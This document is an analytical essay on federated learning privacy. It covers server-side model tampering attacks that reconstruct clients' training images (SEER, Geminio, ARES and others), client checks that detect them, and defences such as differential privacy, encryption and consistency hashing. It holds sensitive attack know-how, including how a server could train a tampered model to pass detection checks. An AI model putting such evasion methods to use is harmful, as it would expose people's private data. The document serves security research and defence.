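The false-alarm rate applies only to honest models, so it should not depend on which attack the server launches in other rounds. Yet with CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and 10 clients, it was 0.339 in the binning runs and 0.073 in the SEER runs. The rates also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.165 and 0.081, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The most likely reason is that the two attacks' original papers used different training protocols or client settings. If so, a client would have to measure the false-alarm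 rate in its own federation rather than take it from a published table.

Uneven data does not fully explain the false alarms either. Carletti and colleagues repeated the tests of SEER and Geminio with evenly distributed data, using three runs of each. Detection was again perfect and most false-alarm rates were at or near zero, but the rate for Geminio on Tiny ImageNet with 10 clients was 0.228. The same setup had produced no false alarms with uneven data.

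### What the curve measures

To see how much the results depend on the thresholds, Carletti and colleagues tried 30 settings between the conservative set and a much stricter "aggressive" one. They plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting to get a ROC curve. The area under the curve was 0.974, where 1 is a perfect detector and 0.5 is guessing.

The area under the curve falls short of 1 almost entirely because of the curve's left-hand end. A line that rose straight from zero to full detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.041, and stayed there, would enclose an area of about 0.98. The area under the curve therefore adds little to the result for the conservative thresholds, which is easier to interpret.

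A client couldn't realistically use the strict end of the range. The threshold there for the 95th percentile is 0.8, and a model whose losses haven't changed has a ratio of 1, so the check would raise an alarm unless the 95th-percentile loss fell by at least a fifth.

The curve also comes from the binning attack, which Algorithm 1 can catch by finding repeated rows in the weights, without using the losses, so loosening the loss and gradient thresholds can hardly lower the detection rate. For SEER and Geminio, Carletti and colleagues report areas under the curve only from a separate test in which clients skipped rounds.

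### Which check caught which attack

The tables give only the combined results of Algorithms 2 and 3, so we can't tell how often each one flagged SEER or Geminio, or whether either would have been enough alone. A SEER model that classifies badly may well have set off the loss checks before its small gradients mattered.

The experiments with Geminio offer a clue about what the loss checks detected. In the evenly distributed version of CIFAR-100, a random set of 64 pictures has about a 53% chance of containing no example of a given class. Carletti and colleagues used a query for every class, so many victims probably held no matching picture, unless the experimenters selected victims that did. Detection was still perfect. A tampered model cannot single out a matching picture if the victim has none, so in those cases the model's poor performance on ordinary pictures must have triggered the alarm.

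This fits the collapse in accuracy that started the investigation, but it weakens the link between the alarm and the leak. In the eight-picture test by Shan and colleagues, Geminio kept the losses of non-matching pictures small. If the models in the later experiment did badly on all pictures, a more carefully trained version might be considerably harder to detect and no worse at reconstruction. Separate detection rates for each algorithm and for victims with and without a matching picture would show how large this effect is.

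### A model that changes too little

Comparison with an earlier model assumes that tampering makes the model change too much. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies an attack that makes it change too little. The server merges the updates honestly for most clients. For a chosen victim, it prepares a second model from the victim's update alone, or from the updates of a small fixed group. Over several rounds, the victim's model fits the victim's data more and more closely, and a model that has memorised its training data leaks more about it.

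They measured the leak through membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular example was in the training data. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.511 to 0.701 on MNIST, from 0.504 to 0.655 on a set of satellite pictures, and from 0.751 to 0.969 on a set of medical images. They name data reconstruction as a further risk, but these figures measure only membership inference.

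Algorithms 2 and 3 should miss this attack in its simplest form. If the server applies FedAvg to a single client's weights, the average is that client's own model. The client then compares the model with itself, so every ratio of two statistics in the loss checks equals 1 and neither gradient statistic falls. A client could look for an exact match, which would be suspicious. But El Mestari and colleagues point out that measuring the distance between models stops working when the server uses an adaptive optimiser. Such an optimiser uses past gradients to adjust each step, so the returned model differs from the client's copy even when nobody else contributed.

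One proposed check is for the client to plant a marker in its update and see whether it survives merging. In one version, the client trains on some examples of its rarest class with wrong labels. Honest merging should weaken the effect of this training, because no other client uses those labels. The client then subtracts the merged model's accuracy on the wrong labels from its own model's accuracy on them. Suppose its own model reproduces 90% of the wrong labels. If the merged model reproduces 10%, the difference is 0.8, which suggests that other clients took part. If the merged model reproduces 85%, the difference is only 0.05, and the client has reason to suspect that the server favoured its update.

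A second version plants a small visual pattern instead of wrong labels, and a third uses fingerprints in the weights or gradients. In attacks on a single client, all three detected the overfitting within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 only if both are 100%. A detector that caught 70% of attacks and whose alarms were real 70% of the time would score 0.7.

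That is well short of the perfect detection rates for SEER and Geminio, although the two measures differ. Much of the gap probably comes from the attack, which uses only updates from ordinary training and resembles the natural effect of uneven data. Unlike passive comparison, the markers require the client to deliberately contribute some bad training examples.

### Attackers who did not know about the checks

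The most serious limit of the perfect detection rates is that Carletti and colleagues, in the November 2025 version of their paper, tested no attack designed to evade comparison with an earlier model. They left out the adaptive variant of Geminio. The detection rate of 1.000 is therefore not an estimate of how often the check would detect an adaptive attacker.

Such an attacker would know the client's baseline under FedAvg without secure aggregation, because the client sends the server its trained weights and later uses that same model as its baseline. The server can run the same two algorithms with that baseline on auxiliary data to see roughly what the client will see. It doesn't have the client's data, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well its auxiliary data matches the client's. Secure aggregation would help by preventing the server from seeing any one client's baseline.

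Carletti and colleagues partly recognise this. They write that future attackers will have to hide the extraction inside the agreed architecture and keep the model's behaviour consistent with that of the previous trusted model. They present this combination as demanding, and it may be, but they did not try to build an attack that does both.

Researchers can now run that test using public code. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published the paper in May 2026, and Carletti and colleagues have released code for their checks and their analysis of the four attacks. A researcher could add agreement with the earlier model to an attack's training objective, then report the detection rate and the quality of the recovered pictures.

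## The case for preventing leakage instead of detecting tampering

A client that protects every update doesn't have to decide whether to trust the model, a decision that a client relying on inspection can get wrong. If the protection works at all, it should also work against unpublished attacks, and against a model that nobody has tampered with but that leaks data because it is overfitted.

This argument holds only if the protection still works when the server has tampered with the model, but researchers have designed and tested most preventive measures against passive servers.

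### Pruning and added noise

A client can prune its gradient by setting the smallest entries to zero before sending it. Shan and colleagues tested this against Geminio on 100 batches of CIFAR-100 images. With 95% of the entries removed, the reconstructions were about as good as with no defence, as measured by LPIPS. With 99% removed, the reconstructions were barely perceptible.

The size of the network explains much of this. ResNet-34, which Shan and colleagues used by default, has about 21 million weights, each with its own gradient entry. Pruning 95% of these entries still leaves over a million, far more than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. Pruning also keeps the largest entries, and under Geminio these probably come mostly from the picture the attacker wants.

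Shan and colleagues also tested random noise whose standard deviation in each layer was a fixed fraction of that layer's largest gradient entry. A fraction of 0.10 hardly affected the pictures, but 0.50 severely degraded them.

They reject the stronger settings because these would also remove information the model needs to learn, but they did not measure the loss of accuracy. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, found that pruning 90% of gradient entries lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 91.2% to 89.7%. The loss at 99% could be much larger. A client can recover some of the lost signal by saving the pruned entries and adding them to its next gradient, although this might just let the attacker reconstruct the image one round later.

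Neither measure comes with a guarantee. The figures of 99% and 0.50 apply to one attack, which was not designed to survive pruning or noise.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee, and it doesn't depend on the attack. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a client's data into an update. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible updates,

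Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If we ignore δ, which is usually tiny, ε = 1 means that including a particular photograph can make an update at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 4 the limit is 55 times, which is a much weaker guarantee.

In DP-SGD, the usual method, the client first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, so with C = 3 a gradient of length 300 shrinks to 3. Clipping limits how far one example can dominate, but it doesn't enlarge the other gradients. If an attack like Fishing has pushed those close to zero, the clipped gradient still makes up nearly all of the batch's gradient. The client therefore adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, enough to hide any single clipped gradient. Since C applies whatever weights the server sends, the privacy guarantee covers tampered models too.

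The client has to do the clipping and add the noise itself, and it has to track the total privacy loss, which accumulates over rounds. The guarantee is for single examples, so if 20 of a client's photographs show the same person, the limit on the privacy loss for all 20 together is about 20ε.

Garov and colleagues tested SEER against DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 batches of 128. They clipped each layer's gradient at C = 3, added noise with a standard deviation of Cσ, and adapted the attack to the clipping.

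| σ | Batches with a successful reconstruction | Average PSNR (decibels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.6% | 24.7 |
| 0.003 | 90.3% | 22.6 |
| 0.005 | 84.0% | 20.4 |
| 0.007 | 43.5% | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 15.3 |

Enough noise defeats SEER by this measure. But a reconstruction counts as a success only if it scores above 19 decibels, so some of the images at σ = 0.01 may still have been recognisable.

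Garov and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that differential privacy needs too much noise to be practical, because they report neither ε nor the accuracy of a model trained with that much noise. Their description also leaves some doubt about whether the client adds the noise to the average of the 128 clipped gradients or to their sum. If the client adds it to the average, one example contributes at most C/128 to each layer, and the noise at σ = 0.01 is 1.28 times that, which is a normal ratio for differentially private training. If the client adds it to the sum, the ratio is 0.01, which gives almost no formal protection.

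Batch normalization also makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch, so clipping gradients one by one doesn't limit an example's total influence. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the network in this test, whatever the value of σ. To get the guarantee, a client needs a network without batch normalization. Removing batch normalization would also remove the dependence between examples that SEER exploits.

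There is better evidence about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Ordinary FedAvg reached 70.0% accuracy, and a differentially private version with ε = 4 reached 29.1%. Two other, more refined private methods reached 51% and 52%. Few federations would accept even the smallest of these losses, but these experiments did not test whether a weaker guarantee would stop SEER or Geminio.

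### Encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The clients encrypt their updates, the server adds them, and the clients decrypt the sum. In principle it doesn't matter how revealing a tampered model has made the gradients, because the server never sees them unencrypted.

How well encryption protects updates depends on who holds the private key. In the default setup of *FedML-HE* (2023), all clients share one private key, so a server that controls a single client can decrypt everyone's updates. *Federated Learning* (2025), which combines homomorphic with conventional encryption, acknowledges the same weakness. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) protects clients from one another despite the shared key, but it still assumes that no client colludes with the server, which is a strong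 assumption if the server can register a client of its own.

Other schemes require several clients to cooperate to decrypt. *Privacy-preserving Federated Learning based on Multi-key Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) tolerates collusion between the server and all but two of the clients. If only one client were honest, the others could subtract their own updates from the sum to get that client's update. But this scheme also assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

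*HE-OFT* (2026) points out that a malicious server can give clients the wrong encrypted message to decrypt. In an ordinary round, this could be one client's update instead of the sum. Honest clients cannot tell, because the encryption hides the contents from them too. *HE-OFT* proves that a protocol in which clients simply decrypt what the server presents cannot meet its security goal against such a server. One remedy is an independent checker that repeats the calculation and compares the results bit by bit. Another is a cryptographic proof from the server that it did the correct calculation.

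Even then, a server that obtains the sum learns as much as it would under secure aggregation, where SEER still recovered images. Some designs let only clients read the sum, but a server that controls a client can read it through that client.

### Checking that everyone received the same model

Secure aggregation and encryption both rely on hiding one client among many. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can defeat this by sending different models to different clients. If 99 of 100 clients receive weights that make their gradients zero, the sum of all 100 updates is the remaining client's update. The attack recovered individual updates perfectly, regardless of the number of clients, and identified which client each came from.

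Clients can prevent this by making sure they all have the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. Each client could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and compare it with the others'. The clients would need digital signatures or a channel outside the server's control, since a server that relays the hashes could alter them.

Clients could also build the comparison into secure aggregation. In a common form of the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the updates are 5 and 3 and the secret number is 40, the clients send 45 and −37, and the server gets the correct sum of 8. If the clients instead derive the secret number partly from the hash of the model, and their models differ, one might add 40 while the other subtracts 71. The server gets 45 − 68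 = −23, which is useless to it. The clients don't have to judge whether a model looks suspicious.

Such a check would catch Geminio as published, because the server sends the tampered model only to the victim and trains the real one with the other clients. It would also catch the attack by El Mestari and colleagues, which gives the victim a separate model. But it would also flag legitimate systems that personalise models for each client.

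Consistency checks, in which clients compare hashes of the model they received, cannot catch a tampered model that the server sends to everyone. SEER works even when all clients receive the same model, and using it doesn't immediately force the server to give up ordinary training. Garov and colleagues let eight clients continue ordinary training from a SEER model and found that the decoder still succeeded on 89% of batches after three rounds, but on only 6% after five. A server could also fill a round with fake clients that confirm whatever hash the victim reports. Consistency checks therefore limit which attacks the server can use, but clients can't use them to determine whether the shared model is safe.

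### How feasible passive attacks are

Another reason not to rely on detection is that the threat may be smaller than it looks. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that their model weights might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended.

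Valadi and colleagues tested passive attacks on modern image networks in conditions that favoured the attacker, mainly using a single image whose label the server knew. Of five networks trained on full-size ImageNet pictures, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attacks when clients computed updates in the normal training mode. Small design choices mattered a great deal. One version of ResNet-18 leaked from batches of 16 small images, while another with the same layers in a different order did not.

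To find out why attacks failed, they moved in small steps from random noise towards the true image and compared how much each step reduced the gradient mismatch with the effect of ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors in training mode, a random step usually did better than the step towards the image, so the mismatch could not guide the search. For two other networks, the step towards the image stood out from the random ones but the attack still failed, probably because many different images fit the gradient about equally well.

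This is good evidence that passive search poses little risk to many current systems. But Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who use generative models of what the data looks like. They also warn that small networks for low-resolution medical images resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

The results are much weaker evidence about active servers, which Valadi and colleagues exclude. They explain the results by arguing that the gradients of ordinary networks contain too little usable information about the input. An active server can change that by training the network so that its gradients carry more, as SEER does. Shan and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect with Geminio. An early search method known to fail on large pictures recovered a 224 by 224 photograph of a handgun from a large batch, and they observed the improvement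 even with a batch of one. They suggest that the amplified gradients make the search easier.

Valadi and colleagues justify leaving out malicious servers partly by citing Carletti and colleagues' evidence that clients can detect tampering. Anyone who uses Valadi and colleagues' results to argue that the overall threat is small is therefore relying on detection.

### Recent defences

New defences try to protect updates while harming training less than differential privacy does. Ren and Zhang published one called NODE in November 2026. The client adds noise at right angles to its gradient g, scaled so that the cosine similarity between g and the noisy gradient is a fixed value α. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. Training can tolerate this because the component along g is unchanged.

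On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.3% at α = 0.2 and to 89.3% at α = 0.1. Under the strongest of five attacks, structural similarity between the original and reconstructed images (1 means identical) fell from 0.99 to 0.24 at α = 0.2 and to 0.08 at α = 0.1. However, none of the five attacks uses a tampered model.

Tampering could matter here because NODE sets its noise by the length of the batch gradient. Ren and Zhang's privacy theorem assumes that no example's gradient is more than b times as long as the average gradient, and the protection it guarantees is proportional to 1/b. If one example supplies the whole gradient of a batch of 256, b is at least 256. The proof also treats the noise as equivalent to that of DP-SGD, although the NODE noise's length and direction depend on the private gradient.

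SEER might be a particular problem for NODE. NODE spreads its noise over all of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, while SEER's secret map for CIFAR images has only 3,072 outputs. If the map weighted 3,072 directions equally, the noise it picked up would have only about a sixth of the gradient's norm. Whether SEER could still reconstruct the image depends on how much of the gradient the map also picks up, so this calculation is a reason to test SEER against NODE but doesn't predict the result.

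In HyperFL++, a system by Guo, Huang and colleagues, a second network called a hypernetwork generates most of the client's model from a private list of numbers. The client sends only the hypernetwork's weights and keeps its final classification layer private. A standard passive attack on single handwritten characters scored 32.6 decibels against FedAvg and 8.9 against HyperFL++. HyperFL++ was also more accurate than FedAvg in most tests.

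The separation may be less complete than this suggests. If the hypernetwork's last layer has biases, their gradient equals the gradient of the weights it generates, so after a single local step the server would still receive much of an ordinary gradient. The private layer and several local steps would make that gradient harder to use. Guo, Huang and colleagues assumed a passive server and tested only this one attack, so they did not examine what a server could extract by tampering with the hypernetwork.

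Two other recent defences also assume that the server follows the protocol. *TIP* (Wang and Su, 2026) adds noise to the fine detail of the most important convolutional filters. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) keeps only the main components of each update. It considers an attacker who knows the defence, and finds that such an attacker can bypass several earlier defences, but this attacker cannot tamper with the model.

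## Does passing the checks cost the attacker reconstruction quality?

Wang and Li argue that an attack cannot both reconstruct data well and stay hidden. Garov et al. and Shan et al. argue that a server can do both if it trains the model with the client's check in mind. The two sides do not address each other's arguments, partly because they treat three claims as one: that clients can detect the known attacks, that every attack must leave some trace, and that finding that trace is practical for a client. Published tests support the claim about known attacks fairly well. The claim that every attack leaves a trace is too strong, because some networks leak data without any tampering. Almost nobody has tested what a client could find if the attacker knew the check.

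### What a trade-off would look like

Let T(θ) be the score that a check gives to a model with weights θ, where a higher score is more suspicious, and let Q(θ) be the quality of the reconstructions that the model allows. The client refuses any model scoring above a threshold τ. The best result that an attacker can get while passing is

Q*(τ) = the maximum of Q(θ) over all θ with T(θ) ≤ τ.

Lowering τ can only shrink the set of models the attacker can use, so Q* either falls or stays the same. Wang and Li are right in this weak sense. The dispute is over how far Q* has fallen by the time τ is within the range of honest models' scores. If one of the best attacking models already scores like an honest one, Q* has not fallen at all. This seems to be the case for SEER against D-SNR.

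Q* is also at least the quality of the best passive attack, because honest models nearly always pass the checks and the server can send one and attack the gradient passively. Hiding therefore lowers reconstruction quality by at most the gap between the best active attack and the best passive one. Passive reconstruction failed on most of the modern image networks that Valadi and colleagues tested, so the gap could be wide. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi passively recovered about 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet pictures for a two-layer network with random starting weights, so a server attacking that network would gain almost nothing by tampering. Better passive methods, such as the one in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, raise the minimum for Q*.

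### Tested and untested pairs

The table compares 13 attacks against four checks. "Adapted" means the attacker designed the model to pass that kind of check. For the check on per-sample losses, the entries are "visible" or "hidden" because Shan and colleagues set no threshold.

| Attack | D-SNR or T-SNR | Trial run | Per-sample losses | Algorithms 1 to 3 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
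| Fishing | Mostly caught, partly adapted | Caught | Visible on one batch | Untested |
| GradFilt | Untested | Untested | Visible on one batch | Untested |
| Pass-through attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Caught | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| LOKI | Caught | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Robbing the Fed | Missed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Binning (Scale-MIA) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught |
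| MKOR | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught |
| SEER | Missed, adapted | Untested | Untested | Caught |
| Geminio | Untested | Untested | Visible on one batch | Caught |
| Geminio, adaptive variant | Untested | Untested | Hidden on one batch, adapted | Untested |
| ARES | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| No More Guessing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Cascading attack, active versions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

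Only 14 of the 52 pairs have a result. In two of them, the attack was fully designed to pass the check, and the check missed it both times, although the Geminio result comes from a single illustrated batch. In the other 12, the check detected the attack 11 times. The exception was Robbing the Fed, which D-SNR missed even though the attack was not designed to pass it.

So a client that runs the right check can detect most of the attacks that anyone has tested against one. The table contains very little evidence about attackers who know the check. Fishing is the only attack that anyone has gradually weakened to measure how hiding affects its success. It lost most of its successes, though Garov and colleagues varied only one parameter. The last column includes no adaptive attackers.

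### Attacks published in 2026

The three attacks from 2026 were published without tests against client-side detection, but their published rules are precise enough to calculate how some of the checks would respond.

*ARES*, from March, keeps the agreed architecture, arguing that clients generally reject or detect changes to it, but does not apply that reasoning to the weights. The attack uses binning in a fully connected layer to recover that layer's inputs. It then looks for the image with the fewest frequency components that would produce those inputs, so it needs neither a trained decoder nor auxiliary data. On batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images, the reconstructions averaged 37 decibels, compared with 15 for Robbing the Fed fitted into the same small network. The paper tests the attack against added noise, coarser gradients, pruning, altered training images and secure aggregation, but leaves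 robustness to "targeted defenses" to future work.

T-SNR as Garov and colleagues defined it would probably miss ARES, because it is computed on the first convolutional layer, where ARES uses random weights. The copying filters start in the second layer. ARES is very effective, but a client that compares neurons using Algorithm 1 should detect it immediately, because every neuron in the binning layer has the same weights.

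The same is largely true of *No More Guessing*, from April, which assumes that clients do not verify the model. All the neurons in the first layer share one weight vector. Over several rounds, the server narrows the gaps between their thresholds until an algebraic test certifies that a gap contains exactly one record. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in a client's sample of income data within 11 rounds. The paper mentions concealment twice in passing, noting that changing the parameters every round makes the attack "less detectable" and that mixed signs in the later layers give "realistic-looking weight distributions". Neither measure hides the identical rows in the first layer. The thresholds are also evenly spaced in the first round, a pattern that Algorithm 1 looks for in the biases.

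An attack that needs many rounds gives the check more chances to detect it. If a check caught only a fifth of tampered models, and its results were independent from round to round, the server would get through 11 rounds undetected about 9% of the time.

The cascading attack that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi published in September comes closest to showing a trade-off. They call earlier active attacks "often easily detectable" but do not run a check on their own. They do report recovery for several degrees of tampering with the same two-layer network. These are the figures for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images:

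| What the server changes | Examples recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (passive attack on random weights) | 21.5% |
| Shrinks the positive first-layer weights by 1% | 40.5% |
| Sets the first-layer biases, without auxiliary data | 90.5% |
| Sets the first-layer biases, using one auxiliary batch | 99.9% |

More tampering lets the attacker recover more data, but it is also easier to detect. Biases in the honest starting network are zero. Under the published rule for attacks without auxiliary data, a neuron meant to respond to two examples in 256 gets a bias of about −19 on average, with a spread of about 14 between neurons. The weights have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Any client that checked the size of the biases would notice the tampering, but Algorithm 1 might not, because it checks whether biases are in order or evenly spaced, and these are neither.

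Even the 1% change is detectable in principle. It moves the average first-layer weight from zero to about −0.002. With some three million weights, chance alone would move the average by only about 0.0003, so the shift is around seven standard errors. This check requires the client to know that honest starting weights average zero, and honest weights need not average zero once training has begun. With those limits, the example supports Wang and Li, because averaging the weights can detect even a small change that nearly doubles the recovery.

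The passive attack, in the top row of the table, recovers a fifth of the batch without any tampering, which counts against the broader claim that every attack must leave a trace. The recovered examples tend to be unusual ones, because the cascade starts with examples that activate neurons few others do. In one batch that the paper follows step by step, the cascade recovered 61 of 256 images, atypical ones first, and then stalled.

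### Whether a second objective damages the model

A client trains only to classify its data, while SEER, a trained attack, is optimised only for reconstruction. Wang and Li argue that this mismatch makes a trace unavoidable for trained attacks, because the client's losses must be high when it starts training. Carletti and colleagues largely found these high initial losses for SEER and Geminio as published.

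A leaky model may still classify well. A network with millions of weights can usually fit the same examples in many ways, and an attacker could search among those for one that also leaks. Wang and Li note that SEER became significantly less effective after as few as five rounds of FedSGD, which suggests some tension between accuracy and leakage. Ordinary training moves the weights away from where the decoder needs them. But that training wasn't optimized to keep them close, so the result can't rule out an accurate model that suits the decoder equally well.

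The argument that an attacker can hide from the checks depends on the secret decoder, which explains why SEER gets past D-SNR. The decoder helps much less against a comparison of losses, because the client has its own labels and can measure how well the model does. To pass that comparison, an attacker has to make the model good at its official task, and keeping the decoder secret does not make this easier.

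Wang and Li also argue that trained attacks fail in realistic settings. Without batch normalization, they say, SEER has to fall back on a fixed threshold, which succeeds about 37% of the time, and they conclude that this makes it ineffective. However, if each attempt isolated one image with probability 0.37, ten independent attempts would do so at least once about 99% of the time, which suggests that SEER could still be effective. They report no experiment on whether the decoder would then work on a network without batch normalization.

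Their point about FedAvg is stronger. SEER needs the client's update to be a plain sum of gradients, all taken at the weights the server sent. Under FedAvg, each gradient after the first local step depends on the examples that came before it, so the sum no longer separates cleanly. This matters less for some hand-built attacks. On skin-lesion images with local batches of eight, *ARES* reports reconstructions under FedAvg that score about twice as many decibels as those of Robbing the Fed.

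Neither argument is about a trade-off, however, because an attack that fails under FedAvg fails whether or not anyone is looking for it. Evidence that realistic training weakens SEER is good news for clients, but it doesn't show how much quality SEER would lose by avoiding detection.

### Whether a client could find the trace

An attack can leave a trace that no practical check can find. The clearest theoretical example concerns backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave when an input carries a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

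The theorem applies to backdoors, not to reconstruction attacks. A backdoor can stay dormant on ordinary inputs because the attacker supplies the inputs that trigger it. A reconstruction attack has to work on the client's ordinary data, which the attacker does not choose, and the client can watch how the model behaves on that data. The theorem does show that a client with all the weights may still be unable to tell whether someone has tampered with them. It does not settle whether a reconstruction attack can be hidden equally well, and there seems to be no comparable theorem proving that it can or that it can't.

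An attacker also doesn't have to preserve accuracy perfectly, because a client with little data can't detect a small drop. If a client holds 64 examples and a tampered model is three percentage points less accurate than an honest one, the tampered model gets about two more examples wrong. No sensible threshold would treat that difference as an attack.

### How related defences fared against adaptive attackers

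Research on neighbouring defences gives some idea of how far results can change once the attacker adapts. Luo and colleagues attacked five defences that alter the client's gradient or training, using small images of handwritten digits. They ran a standard passive search against each defence and then a version adjusted for it. The figures are PSNR in decibels:

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
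| --- | --- | --- |
| CENSOR | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| Prune | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Soteria | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| DGP | 9.7 | 35.6 |

The adjustments were simple, and they worked where the update still contained the information and the standard attack had merely failed to extract it. Prune, Soteria and DGP set some gradient entries to zero, so the attacker ignored the same entries when comparing gradients. PRECODE adds a random step inside the network, so the attacker searched for the random values along with the image. CENSOR, as configured, protects only the first few passes through the data, so the attacker waited until those were over. Luo and colleagues left out defences that add random noise, because the usual adaptation, averaging over the randomness, does not help against them.

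Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a similar pattern outside federated learning. In model inversion, the attacker uses a trained model to try to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. Smith and colleagues changed only the attack's loss function and its step size. On one set of celebrity photographs, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against the NegLS defence, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID.

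Part of that increase comes from a generally better attack, since the same changes raised the figure for an undefended model from 82.3% to 96.9%. The effect also varied with the data. On a second set of faces, the figure for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

The results also depended on which classifier evaluated the reconstructions. For a model trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, one classifier recognised 43% of the reconstructions and another recognised 90% of the same images. Smith and colleagues conclude that a defence should withstand an attacker who adapts to it, and that more than one classifier should evaluate the results.

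These two studies are a good reason to distrust any detection rate measured on attackers that did not know about the check, but they are a poor guide to how much reconstruction quality an attacker would lose by evading it. In both, the attacker changed only its own calculations, after it already had the update or the model, and lost nothing by doing so. An attacker trying to pass a client's check has to change the model it sends, which could well make the reconstructions worse.

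### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would test an attacker who knows the whole check against a client who runs every check on the weights, losses and gradients at once, with a trusted earlier model as the baseline. The researchers would first set the client's thresholds using only honest models, at a false-alarm rate of, say, 1%. This takes a fair number of models, because even if 300 independent honest rounds produced no false alarms, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%.

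The attacker would then train its model both to reconstruct data and to pass the joint check, repeating the training with different weights on passing. Each resulting model gives one point on a graph of reconstruction quality against detection rate. The attacker's training should not use the client's data, since a real server would have only auxiliary data to estimate the client's scores from.

Several comparisons would make the graph easier to interpret. A passive attack on an honest model would give a lower reference point for reconstruction quality, and the same attacker with no check to pass would give an upper one. The second comparison would also separate the quality lost by hiding the attack from any general improvement in the attack, as the undefended model did for Smith and colleagues. Quality needs more than one measure, including the share of images that are recognisable. Running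 every comparison under both FedSGD and FedAvg, with and without batch normalization, would show which of Wang and Li's arguments concern hiding and which concern the training setting.

Geminio is the obvious attack to test first, because Shan and colleagues can train a tampered model in under eight minutes, whereas a single SEER model took up to a week. That makes it practical to measure hundreds of points. If reconstruction quality stayed near its maximum while the detection rate fell to 1%, the same as for honest models, then Garov and colleagues and Shan and colleagues would be right about attackers who know the check. If quality fell to the level of a passive attack, Wang and Li would be right, at least for that attack and that check. A curve between the two seems more likely, and clients could use it to judge how much protection a check provides.

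## Do the checks work in ordinary federated training?

Wang and Li suggest that clients may not need a detector, because ordinary federated training already disrupts the trained attacks. They point out that clients usually take several local steps per round, and that many federations avoid batch normalization. But some clients in a real federation join once and never return, some run on phones, and some have data so unusual that an honest model looks suspicious on it. These conditions make detection harder, and the published experiments cover them only thinly.

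### Local steps and the learning rate

Under FedAvg, a client takes K steps from the weights w₀ that the server sent. Write g_k(w) for the gradient of the client's k-th batch at weights w, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With plain gradient descent, the client's weights change by

w_K − w₀ = −η [g₁(w₀) + g₂(w₁) + … + g_K(w_{K−1})].

The client computes only its first gradient on the tampered weights. By the time it computes the later gradients, its own training has begun to change those weights. Wang and Li argue that this training overwrites the tampering, because the client updates the weights to reduce its classification loss, whereas the server chose them for reconstruction. They call this an "insurmountable barrier" for attacks like SEER.

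Wang and Li's evidence is a test in which Garov and colleagues continued ordinary training from a SEER model. After five rounds, the decoder had almost stopped working. After a single round at five times the learning rate, it still succeeded on 91% of batches, so many small steps did more damage than one large one. This supports Wang and Li, but it is not a test of FedAvg. A FedAvg update still includes the gradient at w₀, mixed with the later ones, and nobody has reported how well SEER's decoder works on that mixture.

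The server can reduce the mixing by making η very small. Suppose a model has one weight w, and an example with target a has the loss (w − a)²/2, so its gradient is w − a. The client starts at w = 0 and trains on an example with target 2, then one with target 4. At the starting weight, the gradients are −2 and −4, which sum to −6. With η = 0.5, the first step moves w to 1, the second gradient becomes −3, and the server works out a sum of −5. With η = 0.001, w barely moves and the sum is −5.998. A small enough η therefore makes FedAvg nearly equivalent to FedSGD with one large batch.

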